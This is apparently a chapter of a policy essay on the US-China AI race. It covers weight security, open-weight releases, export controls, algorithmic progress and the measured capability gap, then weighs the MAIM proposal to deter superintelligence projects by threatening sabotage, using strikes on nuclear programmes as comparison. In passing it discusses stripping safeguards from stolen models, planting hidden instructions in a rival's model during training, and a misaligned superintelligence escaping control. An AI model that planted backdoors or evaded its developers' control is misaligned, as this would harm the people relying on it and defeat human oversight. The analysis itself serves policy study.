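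*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
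| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

If China's leaders came to see an American model as the key to superintelligence, stealing it would be a top priority, so only the fifth security level would be enough. Nevo and colleagues judged that developers could not reach that level with the technology of 2024 and would need years of work and help from governments. Some of the measures they recommend are simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. But a company in a close race will be reluctant to adopt these measures because they slow down its work. Its researchers need the weights to run experiments, and its servers need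 them to respond to customers.

A stolen model goes out of date like any other. To build the next one, the thief also needs training code, data, practice tasks and people who know how to use them. The stolen model helps somewhat, because the thief can run it on its own computers, distil it without limits and use it for research. The thief can also train away the safeguards. But running the model takes chips, so chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could use.

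Research secrets are harder to guard than weights because an engineer can remember the important part. Some thieves also take documents. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

Rivals can also learn a lot without stealing anything. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Security cannot prevent this as long as a company announces its results.

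### Open-weight releases

When a good model's weights are open, a project can download them instead of copying or stealing a model. It can then train the model further and study how the developer built it. Governments cannot track who has done this, so open weights are especially useful to a project that wants to stay hidden.

Releasing weights also helps a developer that is short of chips. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run K3 on their own machines. Moonshot could therefore spread its model around the world without owning the chips to serve it.

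The US government could ban American companies from publishing model weights, but China would lose little. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the one from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Chinese companies also stopped publishing weights, a ban would matter more to countries and groups without strong developers of their own.

### Export controls on models

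The United States has tried to control exports of models as well as chips. The Biden administration's diffusion framework would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the compute of the illustrative run. The framework exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

In 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although Trump's June executive order disclaims any licensing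 requirement.

Withdrawing a model stops rivals from collecting more of its answers and hackers from using it, but it doesn't erase the answers rivals have already saved or prevent them from building a similar model. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), during the withdrawal, that freely available models had come so close to the frontier that governments could no longer confine dangerous hacking abilities to responsible users. Moonshot unveiled K3 sixteen days after Anthropic's models returned.

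"Moot" may be too strong, since even a few months give defenders time to repair their software. Release controls have a different problem with superintelligence, because they take effect after the developer has trained the model, and a misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous before any customer used it.

### Better algorithms

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every T months. After t months, the ability needs only 2^(−t/T) as much compute as before, so a fixed supply of chips buys

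2^(t/T)

times as much as it did at the start. A project with one kth of the chips it needs can reach the ability when this factor equals k, which happens after

t = T × log₂ k months

For a tenfold shortage, log₂ 10 is about 3.32, so the wait is 3.32 × T.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated T at 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, using more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. The estimate is based on how well models predict text and covers the period before reasoning models, so T may well be shorter now. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

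| T | What a fixed chip supply buys after a year | How long a tenfold shortage holds a project back |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times as much | 46 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times as much | 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times as much | 17 months |
| 2 months | 64 times as much | 7 months |

At the central estimate, a project with a tenth of the chips could match a fully supplied project's current capabilities in a little over two years. It would get there sooner if it also obtained more chips. Algorithmic progress would also gradually weaken any treaty limit written as a fixed number of FLOP.

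The formula is too favorable to the smaller project in two ways. First, it assumes that the project gets each improvement as soon as anyone finds it. If Chinese developers need four months to work out an American method, the wait is four months longer, and even a developer that understands a method at once may need three months to train a new model with it. Second, the formula assumes that an improvement is equally useful on any number of chips. Epoch AI notes that some methods, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger training runs. Those methods give the biggest advantage to the company with the most chips.

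Finding algorithmic improvements also takes chips. AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than on final training runs, and many experiments test whether a method still works at a larger scale. A shortage of chips can push engineers to be inventive, as it did at DeepSeek, but Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to find new methods faster. It also doubts that copying those companies' methods could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

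### Research done by AI

If AI systems take over part of the research, T could shrink. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR tracked the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months.

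OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

Speeding up individual tasks shortens T by a smaller factor, because researchers also wait for experiments to finish. Suppose, with invented proportions, that researchers spend half of the eight months thinking and programming and the other half waiting. If AI made the thinking and programming five times faster, T would fall to 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 months, and a tenfold chip shortage would hold a project back for 16 months instead of 27. Even if thinking and programming took no time, T would still be 4 months. The AI could shorten T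 further only by choosing better experiments, so that each discovery needed fewer of them.

These gains will not reach every project equally. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. For a staff of a thousand working 250 days a year, that rate would come to $600 million, which a company with a tenth of the chips could hardly match. Suppose the leader's T fell to 4 months while the rival's stayed at 8. After a year, the leader could do 8 times as much with the same chips and the rival 2.8 times as much, so the leader's tenfold advantage would have grown to 28-fold.

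That holds only if the leader keeps its discoveries secret. If they leak, the rival benefits from research it didn't have enough chips to do itself. So AI-run research could make a chip shortage matter much more or much less, depending largely on how well the leading companies guard their methods.

### The measured gap

Researchers usually measure the distance between American and Chinese AI in time. They take the best open-weight model, which is now normally Chinese, and look up when a closed model first scored as well. Raschka did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight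 model.

The gap is wider in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares this with six to ten months through most of 2025. The results page of Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the field.

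| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited this estimate alongside the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how fast Chinese models were advancing. Epoch AI's October result is still at the lower end of his range, so the estimate has held up fairly well.

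These figures probably understate the real gap. They cover only publicly available models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Some developers also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 tests after the release of R1, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

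Even so, the gap is shorter than a tenfold chip shortage alone would produce. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold each year, as in one of the earlier examples, a rival with a tenth as much should be a year behind. A lag of three to seven months corresponds to a disadvantage of only about 1.8 to 3.8 times, so something must make up the remaining factor of roughly 2.6 to 5.6. That factor is close to the several-fold saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation, though rented and smuggled chips may explain part of it, and the growth rate is a guess.

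If copying explains much of why the gap is short, the gap is weak evidence of how fast a Chinese project would advance with nobody to follow. According to SemiAnalysis, the gap moves in cycles, as a leader jumps ahead and others then work out what it did. On a scale where the best model of each period scores 100 on every test, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had nearly caught GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models.

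A developer that is behind knows which approach works, can train on the leader's model's answers and avoids many failed experiments. It would lose all three advantages if it caught up. Chinese developers also make their own discoveries, which American companies read about and use, so Chinese progress would continue if American progress stopped. It would probably be slower than it is now, but we can't tell how much slower from the size of the current gap.

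A government deciding whether to slow its own companies therefore needs to estimate both how soon China would match the best models Americans have released and how long China would then take to reach superintelligence. The measured gap suggests that matching those models would take a matter of months. Reaching superintelligence from there would depend on China's own research and chips, and could take much longer.

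The gap also matters less for safety than for prestige or profit. A model six months behind the frontier can do whatever frontier models could do six months ago. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. If an American company built a superintelligence and kept selling access to it, a rival might need only months to build one too. If the company kept the system to itself, rivals would not get its answers, but outside experts would have little chance to find out whether the system was misaligned.

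## Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Chip controls and better security slow a project down without changing what its leaders want, whereas a threat of sabotage is meant to influence whether they pursue superintelligence. If American leaders expect China to sabotage any attempt, they may not make one, and Chinese leaders may reason the same way about the United States. Unlike export controls, a threat that worked in both directions would hold back both projects.

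### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such a system of threats, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in March 2025. They predict that states will fear a rival's superintelligence enough to attack the project, and that such attacks are feasible because frontier AI depends on a few huge, exposed data centres. In their view, MAIM is already the default, whether or not anyone has chosen it. They recommend that governments accept this mutual vulnerability and make it more stable.

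Sabotage could become more severe in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on the rival's laboratories. It might then secretly interfere with a training run to make the model worse. If the project continued, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre, then bomb the building or its power supply. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next.

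Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbot services. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They hope MAIM will delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

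### Whether it already describes the situation

If MAIM were the default, governments should be showing some sign of it. Mazarr found in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Secret sabotage might leave no public trace, but a threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

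In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how AGI could affect competition with China. Its author, the former White House official Jacob Stokes, said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence would justify espionage and military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first, according to a South China Morning Post story quoted by ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!*. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless. Stokes's aim differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, since a United States that attacked China's project in order to finish first would give China no reason to hold back.

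Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three parts and gives a rough probability for each, assuming that the United States leads:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

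Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of a delay that might last only six months, which is much less than preventing superintelligence. The figures are one researcher's guesses.

### What a threat needs in order to work

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis takes a checklist of seven conditions from the study of deterrence, which can be condensed to five. The threatening state must be able to see what its rival is doing. Both sides must know roughly which act would trigger an attack (the red line). The rival must believe that the attack would come and that it would work. The rival must also prefer holding back to taking the risk.

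A simple calculation shows how these conditions depend on one another. Let V be the value to a state of winning the race, C the cost of being sabotaged, R the value of holding back, and s the chance that sabotage defeats the attempt. The state holds back if

R > (1 − s)V − sC

Here s is the chance that the rival notices the attempt, times the chance that it then attacks, times the chance that the attack works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the racing state puts each of these at 80%, so that s is about 51%. With V at 100 and C at 10, racing is worth about 44 points, and the threat deters the state only if holding back is worth more than that. If holding back is worth 20, s must be at least 73%, or about 90% for each of the three chances. A threat can therefore fail to deter even when each step is likely to succeed, because the chances are multiplied together.

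### Seeing what the rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that the two countries could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Satellite images don't reveal better algorithms. Progress may be faster than spies can report it. The work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. And a spy who can follow a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too, so the laboratory has good reason to keep all spies out.

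Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek had released V3, the model it built R1 on, a few weeks earlier. The officials seem to have missed something largely public. Still, if they missed that, they could easily miss a secret model.

A state can also mistake a rival's harmless activity for a threat. In one of Arnold's scenarios, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States interprets this as a rush towards superintelligence. Each side knows the other might make such a mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

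Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments would still spy, misread the evidence and panic if nobody had proposed MAIM, but without agreed steps or inspections. This is a good defence of discussing red lines, but it does little to show that the threat would deter, since a state that expects to go unnoticed has little reason to fear an attack.

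They also point out that security at most laboratories is lax, so a capable state can find out a great deal. This may not last, because American companies have strong reasons to protect their models from theft, and the measures that prevent theft also block observation. Delaney therefore lists avoiding the highest of RAND's five security levels among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt. That would leave the weights open to theft by China. One defender of MAIM, in a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, even counts theft as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A narrower gap does help a state that fears domination, but theft also adds a second project that could lose control of a misaligned system.

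Inspections would solve much of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because a state needs to see the rival's project to make a convincing threat, but needs the threat to be allowed to see it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but this would be close to blackmail and the rival would resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary spying and develop into inspection. This could work if governments agreed on inspections while spying was still easy, but it becomes much harder once the laboratories have closed themselves off.

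### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. He and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

A laboratory could move from one to the other without crossing any obvious line. OpenAI's estimate of the research tasks its agents complete unaided doubled between March and October 2026, but no single day's change would have justified an attack. Strategists call this kind of gradual advance salami slicing, because each step is too small to fight over. A company could also keep a few engineers to approve the AIs' decisions and say that people were still in charge.

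Abecassis adds that developers can automate AI research without aiming to. A model that programs better is also better at AI research, and its abilities can grow after training as engineers give it new tools. Even the developers cannot predict these gains well, and a foreign government would be less able to. He also thinks a red line at automated research comes dangerously late. If an intelligence explosion took days or weeks, the rival might not notice in time.

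Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, months or years pass between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts also enforce laws with inexact standards, such as those requiring people to act "reasonably". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would get a plane shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew its planes would never be shot down.

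Vague threats can deter. But everyone can see a power cut caused by a cyberattack or a jet in foreign airspace, so only the response is in doubt. A rival may not know whether an intelligence explosion has happened, and the laboratory may honestly disagree with the rival's judgment. That uncertainty makes a mistaken attack more likely without making anyone more careful.

Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are buildings, so a rival can find them and has years to react. But such a line would also block a great deal of useful AI. Both countries already have large data centres, so they would first have to agree on how much more each could build, which would make the red line part of a treaty rather than a substitute for one.

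### Whether the other side would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to carry out a serious attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be far more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training a model as normal business, so they would see bombing a data centre to stop it as an outrage.

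*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also questions whether either country has the means to carry out the threat. As Mazarr later put it, neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He thinks MAIM requires each government to be confident that its rival takes superintelligence seriously and will act. He worries that if nobody believes a real threat, the United States might carry on and be surprised by an attack that a believable warning would have made unnecessary.

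Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. In 1930, keeping the peace by threatening to destroy whole countries would have sounded absurd. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. They add that spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology without needing much justification.

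The last point is convincing, but mostly for spying and cyberattacks. States already do both and can often deny it, but these are also the least likely to stop a determined project. Threats of attacks that might stop it, such as repeated missile strikes, are the ones a nuclear-armed rival is most likely to dismiss as bluffs. Escalating gradually could make such threats more credible, since a rival is more likely to believe a state that has already carried out smaller ones. But that takes time, and each attack gives the rival a reason to retaliate.

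Secret sabotage is also a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of its source. But they also expect early attacks to serve as a warning that the rival has crossed a line. If a training run fails for no clear reason, engineers may look for a bug, and if they find an intruder, they may suspect a criminal or a competitor. To warn the United States, China would have to reveal its part in the attack and give up the deniability that made the attack fairly safe.

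### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they have a good chance of noticing interference. They can then go back to a copy saved before the attack, rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments in an AI crisis. The players often sabotage each other's projects in secret, which slows both projects, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in these exercises. The results depend on what the players and designers find plausible, so they are only modest evidence about a real conflict.

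Sabotage may also get harder. Zvi expects AI systems to do more of the work and check it for errors, which would leave fewer openings for a human saboteur. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. They consider that dangerously unstable, because a state would have no option between a complaint and an act of war.

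Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that the supply chains for AI chips are fragile, and that fixing these weaknesses would take time that a developer needs for research. They also say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because it can slow a reckless project and reveal how determined the government behind it is.

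That argument is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it falls short for deterrence, because the threat of a delay is unlikely to stop a state that expects the winner to dominate the world. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets outside AI. Punishment could outweigh the gains from even a successful bid for superintelligence, but it also makes a general war more likely.

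Delaney suggests a subtler attack, in which China plants hidden instructions in an American model during training, or simply claims to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military planning, even if the data centre was undamaged. Bluffing would take little effort, but real tampering could leave a very capable model with flaws that neither country understood. The attack might then help create the kind of dangerous AI it was meant to prevent.

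### Why the rival would hold back

Rehman and colleagues argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as it would by letting a rival destroy it, because either way it has no superintelligence. In the earlier calculation, this means R is close to zero. A government would then have to be almost certain of failure before it gave up. With the same values for V and C, s would have to be above 91%, and each of the three chances that make up s would have to be about 97%.

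Mazarr notes that a state might also be able to prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence first. The threat of sabotage would then push a project to hurry through its last months, when its engineers most need time to check whether they can control the system.

Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, above all fully automated AI research. A state could then avoid sabotage by choosing a slower method, without giving up AI altogether. This is their best answer to Rehman and colleagues because it makes holding back worth more. If R rose from 0 to 50, the required s would fall from 91% to 45%. But the proposal works only if the rival accepts the same limit. If the United States gave up automated research and China did not, the United States would fall behind. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also be willing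 to slow its own project, and that attacking while racing ahead would provoke the United States.

Such a bargain would leave out other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia has no frontier project to slow down, so Washington and Beijing would have to offer it something else, perhaps access to the benefits of AI or some say over how fast AI advances.

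### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list the features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find most of them missing or doubtful. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A missile launch | A gradual rise in ability |
| Warning | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Much of the progress is in software |
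| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | A delay of unknown length |
| Chance that the technology escapes control | Very small | Possibly large |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few officials have considered the idea |

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace between the superpowers held because neither could gain by striking first, since the victim would still have enough weapons to strike back. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first on unclear evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

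Hendrycks and Khoja think critics take the comparison with nuclear deterrence too literally. They argue that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of interrupting a project before it succeeds, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They are right that some items on Wildeford and Delaney's list are irrelevant. But if MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, the long nuclear peace is no evidence that it would be stable. The comparison with Iran also offers little reassurance, because China, unlike Iran, could answer an American attack with nuclear weapons.

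Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies and data centres harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of riding out the transition, mentioned earlier, is similar. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would force a country to attack or submit. If he is right, his plan is much safer than MAIM. But it offers less protection against a misaligned system. Dispersing and concealing data centres would also protect careless projects, and would make any later limit on AI harder to verify.

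### If Beijing suspected an intelligence explosion

Suppose that Chinese intelligence suspects an American laboratory has handed its research over to AI. From outside, a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. Beijing might notice that the company had moved many chips from its public service to internal work, that its scientists had stopped publishing, or that it had suddenly tightened security. But a company preparing an ordinary new model might do all these things too, and unreleased models are common. A spy or a stolen message could reveal more.

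Take some invented numbers. Before seeing any evidence, Beijing puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5%. It then sees a sign that would appear in 80% of real cases and 10% of false ones. The chance becomes

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 77%. But one large commercial project could produce both signs, so they may not be independent, in which case the probability would be lower.

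How long Beijing can wait depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. Suppose the first sign takes two months to reach Beijing, the second takes another two, and leaders then need a month to decide and send a warning. If the explosion takes two years, they have 19 months left to negotiate or escalate step by step. If it takes six months, they have one month left, enough for perhaps a single step. If it takes three months, the explosion ends before the second sign arrives, so Beijing would have to act on the first sign alone.

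The kind of attack also affects how much evidence Beijing needs. Suppose its leaders value avoiding an American superintelligence at 100 points. A cyberattack has a 10% chance of stopping the project and an expected loss of 2 points from retaliation. A missile strike has a 50% chance and an expected loss of 30 points. After one sign, the cyberattack has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 0.1 × 100, or 3 points, which exceeds the expected loss, so it seems worthwhile. The missile strike has an expected benefit of only 15 points, so it does not. After two signs, the missile strike's expected benefit rises to about 38 points, and it seems worthwhile too.

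On these numbers, Beijing would launch the cyberattack even when it thought there was a 70% chance that the laboratory was doing nothing unusual. If an attack has few enough drawbacks for the attacker to make the threat credible, the attacker can also justify using it on poor evidence. Even the missile strike, launched when Beijing was 77% confident that the project was dangerous, would hit a harmless project almost a quarter of the time.

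If Beijing's suspicion was false and the company discovered the intrusion, Washington could not be sure whether Beijing had made a mistake or wanted to cripple a commercial rival. Washington would probably help the company close itself off, and Chinese spies would lose some of their access. The new secrecy would look like another sign of an intelligence explosion, making the next false alarm more dangerous. If the suspicion was true and Beijing waited too long, it might face a dominant United States, or both countries might face a system that neither controlled.

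Beijing could also tell Washington what it had seen. Private companies run the leading American projects, so the White House might not know what was happening in the laboratory. It would have as much reason as Beijing to fear a loss of control and, unlike Beijing, could send people into the building. But a vague warning would sound like an attempt to slow down a competitor. To be convincing, Beijing would have to show its evidence and risk exposing the spies who had collected it.

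## What attacks on rival programmes achieve

No government has openly attacked another country's AI project to stop it, so the best evidence on what such an attack would achieve comes from nuclear programmes. States have bombed them in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and malware damaged Iran's. In 1963–64 the United States considered attacking China's programme and decided against it.

### Osirak and Deir ez-Zor

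On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb when an American-led coalition attacked the country in 1991.

Supporters of preventive attacks, which aim to stop a future shift in power before any threat is imminent, often cite Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a success. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli think tank INSS, argues that the raid set Iraq back for much longer than technical delays alone would have done. It makes the same argument about Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor at Deir ez-Zor in Syria.

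Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and outsiders would probably have noticed an attempt. The raid may also have made Saddam Hussein more determined. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

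A simple formula shows how an attack can destroy its target and still backfire:

time to completion = work remaining / effort per year

Suppose a half-hearted programme would need 12 years to finish, and an attack doubles the remaining work (these numbers are invented). The programme now needs 16 years if the leaders respond by increasing their effort by half, but only 8 if they triple it. The attack delays the programme only if it increases the work by a larger factor than it increases the effort.

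Syria did not increase its nuclear effort after the raid. The government depended on North Korean help, did not rebuild the reactor, and was fighting a civil war four years later. A single building that its owner cannot replace is about the easiest target for an attacker. INSS itself warns that Israel's enemies learned from the two raids and made later targets harder to destroy.

### Iran

Iran spread its nuclear work over several sites and built one enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. An enrichment plant uses centrifuges to increase the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion.

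The first major attack was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and its output of enriched uranium soon grew again. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. The worm also spread to other countries, where analysts took it apart, so its makers lost the secrecy that such an attack needs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare Stuxnet to covert interference with an AI training run. In both cases the victim can start again once it finds the cause.

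In December 2024, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer 2024) cited the Osirak strike as a warning about miscalculation. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025. It bombed nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran’s nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

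Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing destroyed machines, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was, so the attackers knew less about what remained of the programme.

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time striking its military and senior leaders (Vogt and Kollars, *Data Center Warfare*, 2026). Because of the new war, nobody can observe how fast Iran would have rebuilt in peacetime, so the argument about how long the 2025 strikes delayed its programme cannot be settled. But both governments evidently still considered Iran dangerous eight months after President Trump had declared its enrichment sites "obliterated". A state that attacks such a programme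 should expect to have to attack it again.

### China in 1963–64

The United States had the opportunity to attack China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action. A State Department study in April 1964 estimated that an attack on the known Chinese sites might put them out of operation for four or five years, but concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks.

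In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear plants. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed that China had used uranium. They had misunderstood which plants mattered most, so a raid based on their intelligence might have destroyed the wrong ones.

China did not use its bomb to dominate Asia, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years of its first nuclear test. This gives governments some reason to doubt their worst fears about what a rival will do with a new technology. It is less reassuring about the risk that a rival will lose control of a superintelligence. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a misaligned superintelligence might not stay where its owner puts it, and the United States might not be able to deter it as it could deter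 China's leaders.

### Patterns across the nuclear cases

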